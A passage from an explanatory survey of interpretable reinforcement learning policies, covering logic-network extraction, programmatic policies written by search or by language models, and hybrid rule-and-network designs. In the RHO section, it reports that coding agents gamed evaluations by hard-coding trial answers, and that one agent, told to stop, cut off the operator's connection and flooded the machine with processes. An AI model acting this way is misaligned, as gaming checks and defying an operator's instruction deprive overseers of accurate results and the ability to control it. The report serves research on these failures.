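The node therefore computes "`has_coffee` and not `plant_right`". With δ = −1, β would be 6 and only the last row would be false, so the node would compute "`has_coffee` or not `plant_right`".

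During training, the weights can take any value, and the size of δ rises gradually from 0.1 to 1, because the network may learn nothing if the logic is strict from the start. The last layer uses *mutex-tanh*, the "MT" in the name, which applies softmax so that the action probabilities add up to 1. Extra penalties push the values towards true or false and, where a single action is best, encourage the network to make only that action true.

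**From network to program.** The translation has four steps:

1. Remove every connection that the policy can do without.
2. Choose a threshold. Set weights below it in size to 0 and all others to 6 or −6, depending on their sign.
3. Remove unnecessary connections again.
4. Turn each "and" node into a rule. A weight of 6 becomes a condition, and a weight of −6 becomes a condition with "not". Each action then gets one rule for every "and" node connected to it.

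The node in the table becomes `c :- has_coffee, not plant_right`. If the best policy is random, step 2 applies only to the first layer, and the program gives a probability for each action. Baugh and colleagues tested this on a short corridor where one square reverses the agent's moves and the agent can see only whether there are walls beside it. The program chose to move right with probability 0.959 when the only wall was on the left, and 0.419 when there was no wall on either side.

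For policies that are not random, the same steps work in reverse to turn a program into a network. Each condition becomes a weight of 6, each negated condition becomes a weight of −6, and all other weights are 0. Baugh and colleagues prove that the program and the resulting network agree on every input. The proof assumes that the weights are already 6, −6 or 0, so it does not cover step 2, which can change what the trained network does.

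In one run, an action's node had weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 on three "and" nodes with outputs of −0.51, 0.92 and −0.78. The weighted sum plus β = 2.05 was about −1.3, so the action was false. After step 2, the weights were all 6, the outputs were −1, 1 and −1, and β was 12. The total became −6 + 6 − 6 + 12 = 6, which made the action true. Another action was also true, so the program output two actions at once.

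### Editing a learned policy

Baugh and colleagues demonstrated the editing in a corridor with three closed doors. The agent sees a grid of three by three squares in front of it, and an extra neural layer turns this view into predicates. One of the learned programs was

```
turn_right :- a5, a8
forward    :- a2
toggle     :- a3
```

where "toggle" opens or closes a door. The training process invented the predicates, and the researchers worked out afterwards what they meant. `a3` means that there is a closed door directly ahead, which is a good reason to toggle. `a2` means that there is a wall in the top right corner of the view. That happens to be a reliable signal to go forward in this corridor, but it would not be in most buildings.

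They then changed the task so that the agent had to toggle the goal square instead of walking onto it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed. To adapt the program, they added one condition to the `forward` rule and wrote one new `toggle` rule. The edited program and the network they made from it both finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining. A second variant needed similar edits.

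On the original corridor, 26 of 32 training runs learned the task, and 25 of those produced programs that solved it in the fewest possible steps.

Larger tasks were harder. In a simplified version of the card game blackjack, the network won 42.2% of games when it chose actions at random according to its probabilities, and the extracted programs won 40.8%. An ordinary network choosing actions the same way won 42.8%. One extracted program contained 37 rules for the "ands" and 201 more for the action probabilities, so translating a network into logic does not always produce a program that is easy to read.

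In a task where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, Baugh and colleagues could not find settings that trained their network from rewards, so they distilled it from an ordinary network. After they thresholded the distilled networks, runs from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting states never finished. The input was a single number encoding all the locations, and some rules listed more than a hundred such numbers to exclude. The programs were also slow. A game of blackjack took about two seconds with the program and less than a thousandth of a second with the network.

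### Rule ensembles and neural fallbacks

A *rule ensemble* adds up the contributions of all the rules that apply, instead of choosing one. For the office robot, `has_coffee` might add 2 to the score for moving right, and `plant_right` might subtract 5. If both are true, the score is −3 and the robot will probably do something else. Each rule is easy to read, but to predict an action, a person has to add up all the rules that apply.

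*Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026) uses a rule ensemble as the actor and a neural network as the critic. It reports that this combination performed as well as or better than representative neural and symbolic methods in seven environments. In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar result against three standard neural algorithms. These results are encouraging, but good returns alone do not show that an ensemble is small enough for a person to follow.

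Another option is to let a neural network take over when no rule applies. In *Deduction with Induction*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues extract rules during training and use the first one whose conditions hold to choose the agent's next subgoal. If no rule applies, a neural policy usually chooses it. The method sped up learning on three Atari games, but the rules explain only the choices made with them.

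### What each method needs in advance

| Method | Inputs | Limits that people set on the rules | Needs a trained network first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Measurements or predicates | Size of the tree | Yes |
| SYMPOL | Measurements or predicates | Depth of the tree | No |
| *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* | Predicates from a hand-written encoder | Templates for the rules | No |
| NUDGE | A list of objects, and functions that compute predicates such as `closeby` | Which predicates may appear, and how often | Yes |
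| Neural DNF-MT | True-or-false inputs, or an extra neural layer that produces them | Number of "and" nodes | Only for the taxi task |

These requirements limit what the comparisons with neural networks show. In NUDGE's experiments, for example, the neural agents also received lists of objects, so the results do not show that rules would beat a network that learns from images. An office robot with only a camera would need an object detector before NUDGE could choose a move. Neural DNF-MT can learn its own predicates, but then someone has to work out what they mean.

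## Policies written as programs

A *programmatic policy* is a policy written as source code. Besides the tests found in a decision tree, it can contain arithmetic, loops, stored values and calls to other programs. If the office robot should slow down smoothly as it approaches a plant, a decision tree needs a separate leaf for every speed, while a program can compute them all with one line, such as `speed = min(1, 0.8 * distance)`.

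There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so researchers often search within a *domain-specific language*, a small programming language with only the parts that one kind of task needs. A grammar defines which programs belong to the language. For the office robot, it could be:

```
E ::= A | if B then E else E
B ::= has_coffee | plant_left | plant_right | above_machine | above_office
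A ::= left | right | up | down
```

Here `::=` means "can be" and `|` means "or". You write a program by starting with E and replacing capital letters until none remain. For example, E can become `if B then E else E`, and then `if plant_left then up else left`. The grammar also limits which programs a search can find. This one has no numbers, so none of its programs can adjust the robot's speed.

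### A program that drives a racing car

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that steer and accelerate a car in the racing simulator TORCS. They built their grammar around the *PID controller*, a standard engineering device for keeping a measurement close to a target. It adds up three terms, each multiplied by a constant:

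- P is the present error, the target minus the latest reading.
- I is the sum of recent errors, in this case the last five.
- D is the previous reading minus the latest one, which counteracts rapid changes.

In simplified form, the grammar is:

```
E ::= C | if B then E else E
C ::= c₁ × P + c₂ × I + c₃ × D
B ::= (weighted sum of sensor readings) > 0 | B and B | B or B
```

The researchers therefore decided in advance that the policy would switch between PID controllers. The search had to find the constants, the sensors to use and the conditions for switching.

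Like decision trees, programs are hard to learn directly from rewards, so the search mainly tries to match a neural network that already drives well:

1. Train the network, let it drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. List program templates that the grammar allows, short ones first. Tune the constants in each to bring its outputs close to the network's. Test the closest programs on the track and start from the one with the highest reward.
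3. Drive with the current program and add situations from that drive to the records, along with the actions the network would have taken.
4. Tune templates similar to the current program and switch to the one that is closest to the network on all the records.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

As in DAgger, step 3 adds examples of how to recover from the program's own mistakes, such as steering towards a wall.

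Rewritten for readability, the resulting program for acceleration is:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line: target = 0.44
else: target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − rpm)
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 × (previous rpm − rpm)
```

where `rpm` is the engine speed on the simulator's scale. Suppose it has been steady at 0.42. On the centre line, the output is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the car speeds up. Anywhere else the errors are negative and the output is −0.08. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term subtracts another 0.49.

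The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors, and neither measures the road ahead. Anyone who reads it can see that the car does not slow down for a bend until it has left the centre line, so it must always drive slowly enough to get through any bend safely. Verma and colleagues found that their programs were slower than the neural network but steered more smoothly, tolerated more noise and transferred better to new tracks.

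### Searching among vectors, and programs with modes

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes two later methods before testing all three. LEAPS, by Trivedi and colleagues (2021), generates programs for Karel, a simple robot in a grid world. The programming language has loops, conditions, actions such as `move` and `turnLeft`, and tests such as `frontIsClear`.

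LEAPS first generates random programs from the grammar. It then trains a neural network to compress each program into a vector (a list of numbers) and to reconstruct the program from that vector. Training also pushes programs that behave alike towards nearby vectors. To solve a task, LEAPS decodes many vectors into programs, runs them, and concentrates its next attempts around the vectors whose programs did best. Searching by small changes to a vector is easier than searching by edits to code. After the search, the robot needs only the program.

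Inala and colleagues (2020) learned policies as state machines, which resemble reward machines but output actions instead of rewards. In one example, a car has to leave a tight parking space. In its first mode, it drives forward and to the left. When the car in front is within a distance of 0.30, it switches to a mode that reverses to the right. It alternates between these modes until it has cleared the car in front, then straightens up. During training, a teacher searches for sequences of actions that work well and that a state machine could reproduce. A student then groups the actions into modes and looks for simple conditions for switching between them.

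### Do programs generalise better?

The papers behind all three methods reported that programs performed better than neural networks in conditions absent from training. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that this resulted more from how the researchers had trained the networks than from the programs themselves. In the racing experiments, the networks drove faster than the programs on the training tracks, so the programs may have got through sharper bends on new tracks simply because they drove slowly.

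To test this, they trained networks with a more cautious reward. At each step, the reward is

β × V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and the cautious version uses β = 0.5. Every term contains V, so going faster pays only if β cos θ is greater than |sin θ| + |d|. For a car on the centre line, this means an angle of less than 45° with the original reward and less than 27° with the cautious one.

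The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. For networks that crashed, it gives the average distance they covered first.

| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 | 10 of those 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 | 9 of those 13 |
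| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 | 4 of those 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 | 4 of those 4 |

With the original reward, all three networks crashed on every new track. With the cautious reward, most networks that had learned their training track also completed the new ones, but many never learned the training track, so the method is unreliable. The networks trained on Aalborg lapped faster than the program there and on both new tracks, so a policy does not have to be as slow as the program to generalise. The result shows that networks can generalise on these tracks, but it does not show that the programs generalised because they were slow. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that a program optimised for speed would crash too, but they did not test one.

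For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the difference came from what the agents could observe. The programs could test only the squares next to the robot, while one of the original networks received the whole grid as input. Another received only the neighbouring squares but had a complex type of memory that is hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the neighbouring squares and its last action as input. The last action matters because the surroundings on a staircase can look the same on the way up and on the way down.

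All agents trained on 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids. Each table cell gives the average return on those grids, then the return on a 100 × 100 grid. The maximum return is 1.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, complex memory | Network, last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 |
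| TopOff | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.01 | 0.63, 0.15 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.36, 0.37 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.00 | 0.32, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.04 |

The simple network matched or beat the programs on every task. In the maze, for example, an agent that sees only the neighbouring squares can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. Harvester, where the robot has to collect markers from all over the grid, is the one remaining failure. No agent of either kind scored above 0.04 on the large grid.

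The parking results were less clear. When the parking space was tighter than in training, the state machines' success rate fell from 26% to 16%, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. The state machines' rate fell less, but it was already low. Two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 test cases, which none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues leave open the possibility that programs have an advantage. They argue that a fair comparison should give both kinds of policy the same sparse observations and use tasks that require something networks struggle to learn, such as storing and retrieving items in a queue. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall is no longer enough. They used FunSearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a scoring function picks the best. After 21 rounds, it had produced breadth-first search, which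 checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program scored 1.00 on both small and large mazes, while a neural network with memory scored 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

This test has the flaw that the rest of the paper criticises. The program reads the full map of the walls and the goal's position, but the task is meant for an agent that senses only the squares around it. The program's result also comes from a single run. A queue is useful for this task, but the experiment does not separate its effect from the effect of having the map.

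### Language models as programmers

FunSearch wrote its maze policy in Python, without a domain-specific language. Earlier searches needed a small language because they had to work through the possible programs with little guidance. Because a language model is trained on a great deal of code, it can propose sensible programs in a general-purpose language and revise them when they fail.

*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds images to this loop. Its method, MLES, keeps a pool of 16 Python policies, each with a short explanation of its strategy, a score, and images of what happened when it ran. MLES picks policies from the pool, favouring those with high scores, and asks the model for one of four things: a policy with a different strategy, a policy built on what several good ones have in common, a repair for a fault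 visible in the images, or better values for the constants. An image can show, for example, that a craft tipped over just above the ground, when the score shows only that the landing failed. The scores alone determine which policies stay in the pool.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and two standard tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving a car from camera images. On both, the programs performed about as well as networks trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In the previous section, hard decision trees did much worse than a network on the landing task, and their lack of arithmetic may well be why. The networks and MLES had the same number of simulated runs, 10,000 for landing and 8,000 for driving, so the comparison does not show which would do better with more training.

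**AutoHarness.** Language models can also play games directly, but they often break the rules. Illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a chess competition between models. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) had the same model write code to prevent illegal moves. One function, `propose_action`, suggests a move, and another, `is_legal_action`, checks whether a move is legal.

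The model drafts both functions, `is_legal_action` and `propose_action`, and the system plays with them until it tries an illegal move or the code crashes. It then sends up to five failures back to the model with their error messages. The model revises both functions if `is_legal_action` accepted an illegal move, but only `propose_action` if the move was correctly rejected. The system keeps many versions in a tree and chooses which to revise next, balancing versions that already work well against less explored ones. This took 14.5 rounds on average, but 64 for chess.

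During play, the language model chooses a move, `is_legal_action` checks it, and the model must choose again if the move fails. When Lou and colleagues tested this on new games, it eliminated illegal moves in all 145. That is strong evidence but not a proof, because the tests cover only the positions that came up. The check is also simpler than a shield, since it tests only whether a move is legal now, not whether it leads to problems later.

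With the check, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its two-player matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, it averaged 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without the check.

Lou and colleagues then had the model write the whole policy for the same 16 one-player games, so that no language model was needed during play. A version that made an illegal move scored 0, and any other scored between 0.5 and 1, depending on its reward.

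| Player | Average reward in 16 games |
|---|---|
| Python policy written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.635 |

The code's lead over GPT-5.2 with high effort is small. GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the code in three, and they tied in the other eight. The code's advantage in cost is clearer, since the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640 and running the code cost almost nothing. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. Lou and colleagues did not try complete policies for two-player games, which usually require a search through the opponent's possible replies.

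### A robot's code, evolved and then frozen

In robotics, there is also a practical reason to stop calling a language model once the policy is finished, because each call delays the robot's next movement. CaP-Agent0, an earlier system, called a language model up to 66 times per attempt to write and correct code while the robot worked. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) moved all the writing and correcting into training. Its policy is a *repository*, a collection of code files that work together.

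In each round, a coding agent receives one version of the repository and a report on its failures. It can edit any file, run the code in a simulator and use another model to describe what changed in the scene. The system tests the new version on a few trials, usually two, and rejects it if it scores no better than its parent, though some runs also accepted ties. It then tests accepted versions on a larger set of trials. The system keeps whichever versions are needed to preserve the best result on each trial, even those with poor averages, because later rounds may build on them. After the last round, the version with the highest average becomes the policy, and its code no longer changes.

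Elmaaroufi and colleagues tested RHO on two sets of simulated tasks. Robosuite has seven tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object between two arms. LIBERO-PRO moves the objects or changes the instructions in familiar household tasks. The table includes two *vision-language-action models*, OpenVLA and π0.5, which are neural networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements.

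| System | Robosuite | LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | not reported | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | not reported | 12.8% |
| CaP-Agent0, up to 66 calls per attempt | 68.3% | 18.2% |
| CaP-Agent0, no corrections during the attempt | 24.0% | not reported |
| RHO, no calls to write code during the attempt | 70.0% | 45.0% |

On Robosuite, RHO did about as well overall as the older CaP-Agent0, but their results differed by task. RHO succeeded in 86 of 100 handovers between two arms, compared with 20 for CaP-Agent0, but restacked cubes only 54 times, compared with 89. Neither could fit a nut onto a peg. RHO's search matters a great deal, since a single session with the same coding agent produced a policy that succeeded only 30% of the time. The full search took 200 rounds, about 79 hours and an estimated $2,821 in model fees.

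The coding agents also cheated in early runs, for example by hard-coding the answers to particular trials. After being told to stop, one agent cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer by launching endless copies of a process. Elmaaroufi and colleagues concluded that instructions were not enough to prevent cheating, so they isolated the agents from the scoring code. Their checks found no serious cheating in the main Robosuite run.

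Other groups have adopted the same division between writing the code and running it. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes ACE-CaP-0, whose final program still reads the sensors but runs without the coding agent. *ASPIRE* (2026) stores repairs that have passed testing and reuses them as guidance for later tasks. *Encore* (September 2026) called ASPIRE the strongest published system of its kind on LIBERO-PRO, but noted that it was helped by human-written rules, such as how far the gripper must close to count as holding something.

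### What is still neural, and how long the code gets

RHO's policy still depends on neural networks when it runs, although no language model writes code at that stage. To pick up a cube, the code calls SAM 3 to outline the cube in the camera image, or Molmo to point to it. It can also call Contact-GraspNet to suggest a grip. Ordinary code then calculates the cube's position, plans the movement and determines whether to try again. A person can read that code, but it doesn't show how SAM 3 identified the cube's pixels. *RoboEvo²* (2026) also lets a program hand over part of the movement to a trained neural policy. The code first brings the robot into position, and the system observes the scene again after the neural policy runs.

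An error in a neural component can make correct-looking code do the wrong thing. RHO did worst on LIBERO-PRO when the target object had moved and another object stood in its old place, succeeding 12.2% of the time. In 325 of the 439 failures, the gripper missed the object but the function `verify_grasp_lift` reported a successful lift. The function searched the image for the object again and accepted the wrong object, or noise near the gripper, with a match score of about 0.02. The robot then moved its empty gripper to the target location and opened it.

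Elmaaroufi and colleagues could trace most of these failures to one function, which would be much harder in a vision-language-action model. A careful reader might have noticed beforehand that the function accepted such weak matches, but would have had to find it in a long program. The LIBERO code grew from 427 lines in round 2 to 2,016 in round 32, as the agent added lists of grips to try and special cases for particular objects. When objects had moved, the policy succeeded about a third of the time with barbecue sauce and orange juice, which had their own code, and never with ketchup or cream cheese, which did not. Each special case is easy to read, but together they make it hard to predict what the robot will do with a new object. The racing program avoids this problem because it is only a few lines long.

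Requiring code to follow a set structure can reduce performance. When Qwen3.6-27B wrote the policies, free-form code succeeded in 35.0% of Robosuite trials, and code that had to be a state machine succeeded in 18.1%. *Behaviour trees*, another structured format, reached 33.9%, but Elmaaroufi and colleagues caution on their project page that a different model wrote those.

A less strict structure has worked better. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play*, Yoo, Li and colleagues (2026) had their system write every decision as an if-else test, such as "if the bottle did not rise, open the gripper and try a different depth". On their version of the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, the system succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 52.0% for ASPIRE and 39.7% for RHO, all using the same language model.

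Their main idea is to have another AI agent study the policy and its recorded runs, look for a weakness, and change the scene to expose it. For example, if the code locates objects only at the start, the agent might move one halfway through. The coding agent then repairs the policy, and the system keeps the repair only if it helps in the new scene and doesn't make the policy worse in earlier ones. On LIBERO-PRO, this raised the success rate to 76.9% for their own system, 72.6% for ASPIRE and 55.7% for RHO.

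The improvement came mostly from access to the code. In a smaller comparison on 12 tasks, the second agent raised the average success rate by 14.8 percentage points when it could read the code, but by 2.5 points when it saw only the recorded runs. Random changes to the scene did not help. Programmatic policies therefore have a practical benefit even when no person has time to read 2,000 lines.

The improvements carried over to a real robot arm, although all the training took place in simulation. The policy's successes rose from 8 to 20 out of 20 when the task was to put a can in a box, from 0 to 20 when the researchers moved the box during the attempt, and from 0 to 14 when they hid the can from the main camera. Yoo and colleagues left the perception tools unchanged, and they warn that an undetected error in those tools can mislead both the second agent and the policy.

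## Rules that steer or block a neural policy

A *hybrid policy* uses both a neural network and explicit rules to choose actions. The rules have the least influence when they only guide the network during training and the network then acts alone. In a weighted mixture, both contribute to every action. Rules can also choose which of several neural skills is in control, or block actions outright. Of these four designs, only blocking can guarantee that the office robot never drives into a plant.

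### Advice during training

An agent that learns Q-values has to try actions that do not look best yet. In *ε-greedy exploration*, the agent picks a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. ε starts high and is gradually lowered during training. Random moves will rarely earn a reward if the agent must first find the right key, open a door and reach a goal.

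*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses rules to direct this exploration. Its method, SR-DQN, gives each action a weight of ρ if the rules recommend it and 1 − ρ if they do not, where ρ is the confidence in the rules, and then scales the weights to add up to 1. If ρ is 0.8 and the rules recommend one of the office robot's four moves, the robot picks that move when exploring with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = 0.57, instead of 0.25. If the rules recommend nothing, all moves are equally likely.

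The rules also influence the moves that are not random. Before picking the highest Q-value, SR-DQN multiplies each one by 1 + εw, where w is ρ for moves the rules recommend and 1 − ρ for the others. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the network gives a recommended move a Q-value of 0.50 and another move 0.55. With ε = 0.5, these become 0.70 and 0.61, so the agent follows the rules. With ε = 0.05, they become 0.52 and 0.56, so it follows the network.

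Other researchers' programs had learned the rules on easy versions of the tasks, such as a 5 × 5 grid with one key. SR-DQN used them on larger grids with up to four keys. On an 8 × 8 grid with one key, it did about as well as DQN, the standard neural form of Q-learning. With two or four keys, its average return was more than twice DQN's. On a 16 × 16 grid, it was the only method to get acceptable returns with one or two keys, and every method did poorly with four. Evaluating the rules added at most about 5% to training time.

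The agent did worse when ρ was at most 0.5 or close to 1. At 0.5, all actions have the same weight, so the rules have no effect. Near 1, the agent relies too heavily on rules from simpler tasks.

*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* adapts the idea to PPO, whose network outputs a probability for each action. It proposes two methods:

- **H-PPO-Product** changes which actions the agent tries. It multiplies the probability of each recommended action by 1 + λε, where λ is at most 1, and rescales the results. The most the rules can do is double the odds of a recommended action. If the network gives it a probability of 0.10, the rules can raise this to 0.20/1.10 = 0.18. The influence falls to zero during training.
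- **H-PPO-SymLoss** leaves the agent's choices alone and adds a term to the training objective. The term compares the network's probabilities with reference probabilities from the rules, for example 0.57 for a recommended move and 0.14 for each of the others. If a move turns out better than expected, the term pushes its probability up, but only to 1.2 times the reference. That is 0.69 for the recommended move and 0.17 for any other.

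H-PPO-Product was better at finding rewards in long tasks, and only it came close to the best possible return on the 16 × 16 grid with four keys. H-PPO-SymLoss can only strengthen successes that the agent has already had. In a task with coloured balls, the agent had to touch red then green, and also blue then cyan, but the rules covered only red and green. H-PPO-Product achieved the highest return, almost 0.6, while H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than PPO without rules.

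Neither paper tested deliberately false rules. The closest case is an office task in which the robot must deliver both coffee and mail, using rules learned for coffee alone. Once the robot has coffee, the rules send it to the office, even if it has not collected the mail. SR-DQN still ended with the highest average return of the methods in its comparison. H-PPO-Product learned quickly but levelled off at a return just above 0.65, and H-PPO-SymLoss overtook it. Fading advice therefore tolerates rules that are wrong in some situations, but there is no evidence on whether it tolerates rules that are wrong in most.

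### Logical pretraining, then free optimisation

In *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026) separate the advice from the rest of training to prevent a form of reward hacking common in the Atari game Kangaroo. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb several floors to rescue her joey. But punching monkeys earns points immediately, so neural agents often stay in a corner and punch them until time runs out.

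Their method, H²RL, starts with small policies for subtasks such as "climb up". Weighted logic rules choose among these policies, and a gate mixes the resulting action probabilities with those of a new neural network. The network learns while the rules steer the agent towards the joey. The researchers then remove the rules, the subtask policies and the gate, and continue training the network on the game's ordinary reward.

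The table shows how often agents reached each floor of Kangaroo before this free training. DQN and C51, two neural forms of Q-learning, learned from recorded gameplay from the rules and subtask policies.

| Agent | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Floor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, DQN or C51 without rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules and subtask policies alone | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| PPO mixed with the rules | 100% | 60% | 50% |
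| DQN or C51 after pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DQN and C51 did much better than the play they had learned from, perhaps because Q-learning can combine the best parts of different runs. PPO without rules did not climb even when Ye and colleagues gave it the list of objects that the rules use.

After free training, the pretrained PPO network averaged 131,842 points in Kangaroo, compared with 14,592 for ordinary PPO. In Donkey Kong it averaged 216,793, compared with 4,536, although its scores varied widely. In Seaquest, a submarine game, all three algorithms scored lower with pretraining than without it. Ye and colleagues suggest that their rules or subtask policies for that game may have been poor.

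The final agent is an ordinary neural network. It needs no object detector and spends no time on logical reasoning, but nobody can read the rules in it, and nothing stops it from breaking them.

### A weighted mixture of rules and network

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, keep the rules running after training. Their policy is

π(a) = β × π_neural(a) + (1 − β) × π_logic(a)

where π_neural(a) and π_logic(a) are the probabilities that the network and the rules give to action a. The weight β is between 0 and 1 and changes with the situation. The network works from the screen image and the rules from a list of objects.

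In Kangaroo, another set of rules determines β. These rules give more weight to the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and to the logic when nothing is nearby. The example below keeps the two sets of probabilities fixed to show the effect of β.

| Action | Network | Rules | Mixture, β = 0.8 | Mixture, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punch | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Climb | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
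| Move right | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a monkey nearby and β at 0.8, the kangaroo will probably punch. With β at 0.1, it will probably climb.

GPT-4o wrote the rules and the Python functions for their predicates. Training adjusted the rules' weights and penalised values of β close to 0 or 1, because the agent might otherwise use only the network or only the rules. To test whether the network could make up for missing knowledge, Shindo and colleagues did not tell GPT-4o that the player can punch monkeys in Kangaroo, shoot enemies in Seaquest or jump over barrels in Donkey Kong.

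The table gives scores on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100. NUDGE, described in an earlier section, uses a neural teacher to find weighted logic rules.

| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98.4 | 26.1 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 61.3 | 14.8 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 3.5 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

BlendRL's lead over NUDGE was largest in Kangaroo, where both beat the human player. In Seaquest, an agent using only rules did no better than random play because it could not aim well. PPO could aim, but it never surfaced for oxygen. When Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies or barrels from the games, PPO scored 0 in all three, while BlendRL averaged between 113 and 263 points, with large variation between runs.

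People can read BlendRL's rules and the rules for β, but they explain less of an action the higher β is. The mixture also cannot enforce a prohibition. Suppose the office robot's rules give a move into a plant a probability of 0, the network gives it 0.5, and β is 0.1. The robot will make that move with probability 0.05. In Kangaroo, β is highest when danger is near, so the rules have the least influence when a mistake would do the most harm.

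### Rules that choose among neural skills

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* that rules for individual joystick movements quickly become too numerous to read. In their system, NEXUS, small neural networks called *skills* control the movements, and a rule-based *meta-policy* chooses which skill to use at each step.

In Seaquest, the player has to rescue divers and bring them to the surface before the submarine's oxygen runs out. The three skills are fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing, and each has its own reward function written in human-readable code. Since Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, every step trains all three skills, whichever one is in control.

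Emunds and colleagues compare three kinds of meta-policy.

A neural network estimates the game score that each skill would lead to and chooses the skill with the highest estimate. An observer can see which skill is active but not why the network chose it.

**Symbolic.** A fixed list of rules makes the choice. The rules for Seaquest are:

```
if oxygen is low or all divers are on board: surface
else if an enemy is close:                   fight
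else if a diver is available:                rescue
else:                                        fight
```

In the neuro-symbolic policy, rules determine which skills are allowed, and a network chooses among them. Fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed if a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed if oxygen is low or all divers are on board. When a diver and an enemy are both in view, the network can choose based on how close each is, which would take many more rules to do without it.

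However, the neuro-symbolic version cannot require an action. When oxygen is low, the symbolic rules always select the surfacing skill, but the neuro-symbolic rules only permit it. In the experiments, the network chose to surface in 70% of the steps where the rules allowed it. The network's choices helped the agent, since performance dropped clearly when Emunds and colleagues replaced them with random choices among the allowed skills.

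#### How much simpler the rules are

The researchers compared the Seaquest rules with NUDGE's rules for the same game. They counted the rules and the predicates in them, and calculated the average number of conditions that must be checked to reach a decision.

| Policy | Rules | Predicates | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
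| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The four outcomes of the symbolic rules take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, for an average of 3. This average treats the outcomes as equally common, which they are not in a real game. The comparison also favours NEXUS because the researchers count every condition in each NUDGE rule that fails, although a reader could stop at the first false one. If every failed rule took only one check, NUDGE's average would be 10.4, still more than three times as high.

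The larger difference is that NUDGE's 16 rules determine the submarine's movements and shots, while the four NEXUS rules determine only which skill to use. The skills are neural networks, and the table omits their weights. Emunds and colleagues claim to explain why the agent selects a skill and what that skill's training rewards, but they acknowledge that how the skill carries out its task stays opaque. They did not test how well people understand the agents.

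#### Performance and simplified games

NEXUS is built on PQN, a fast form of neural Q-learning. Agents can get high game scores through reward hacking, so the researchers also counted rescued divers in Seaquest and measured progress up the floors in Kangaroo. They then removed the threats from both games without retraining the agents.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers rescued | Divers, no threats | Kangaroo level completed | Level completed, no threats |
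|---|---|---|---|---|---|
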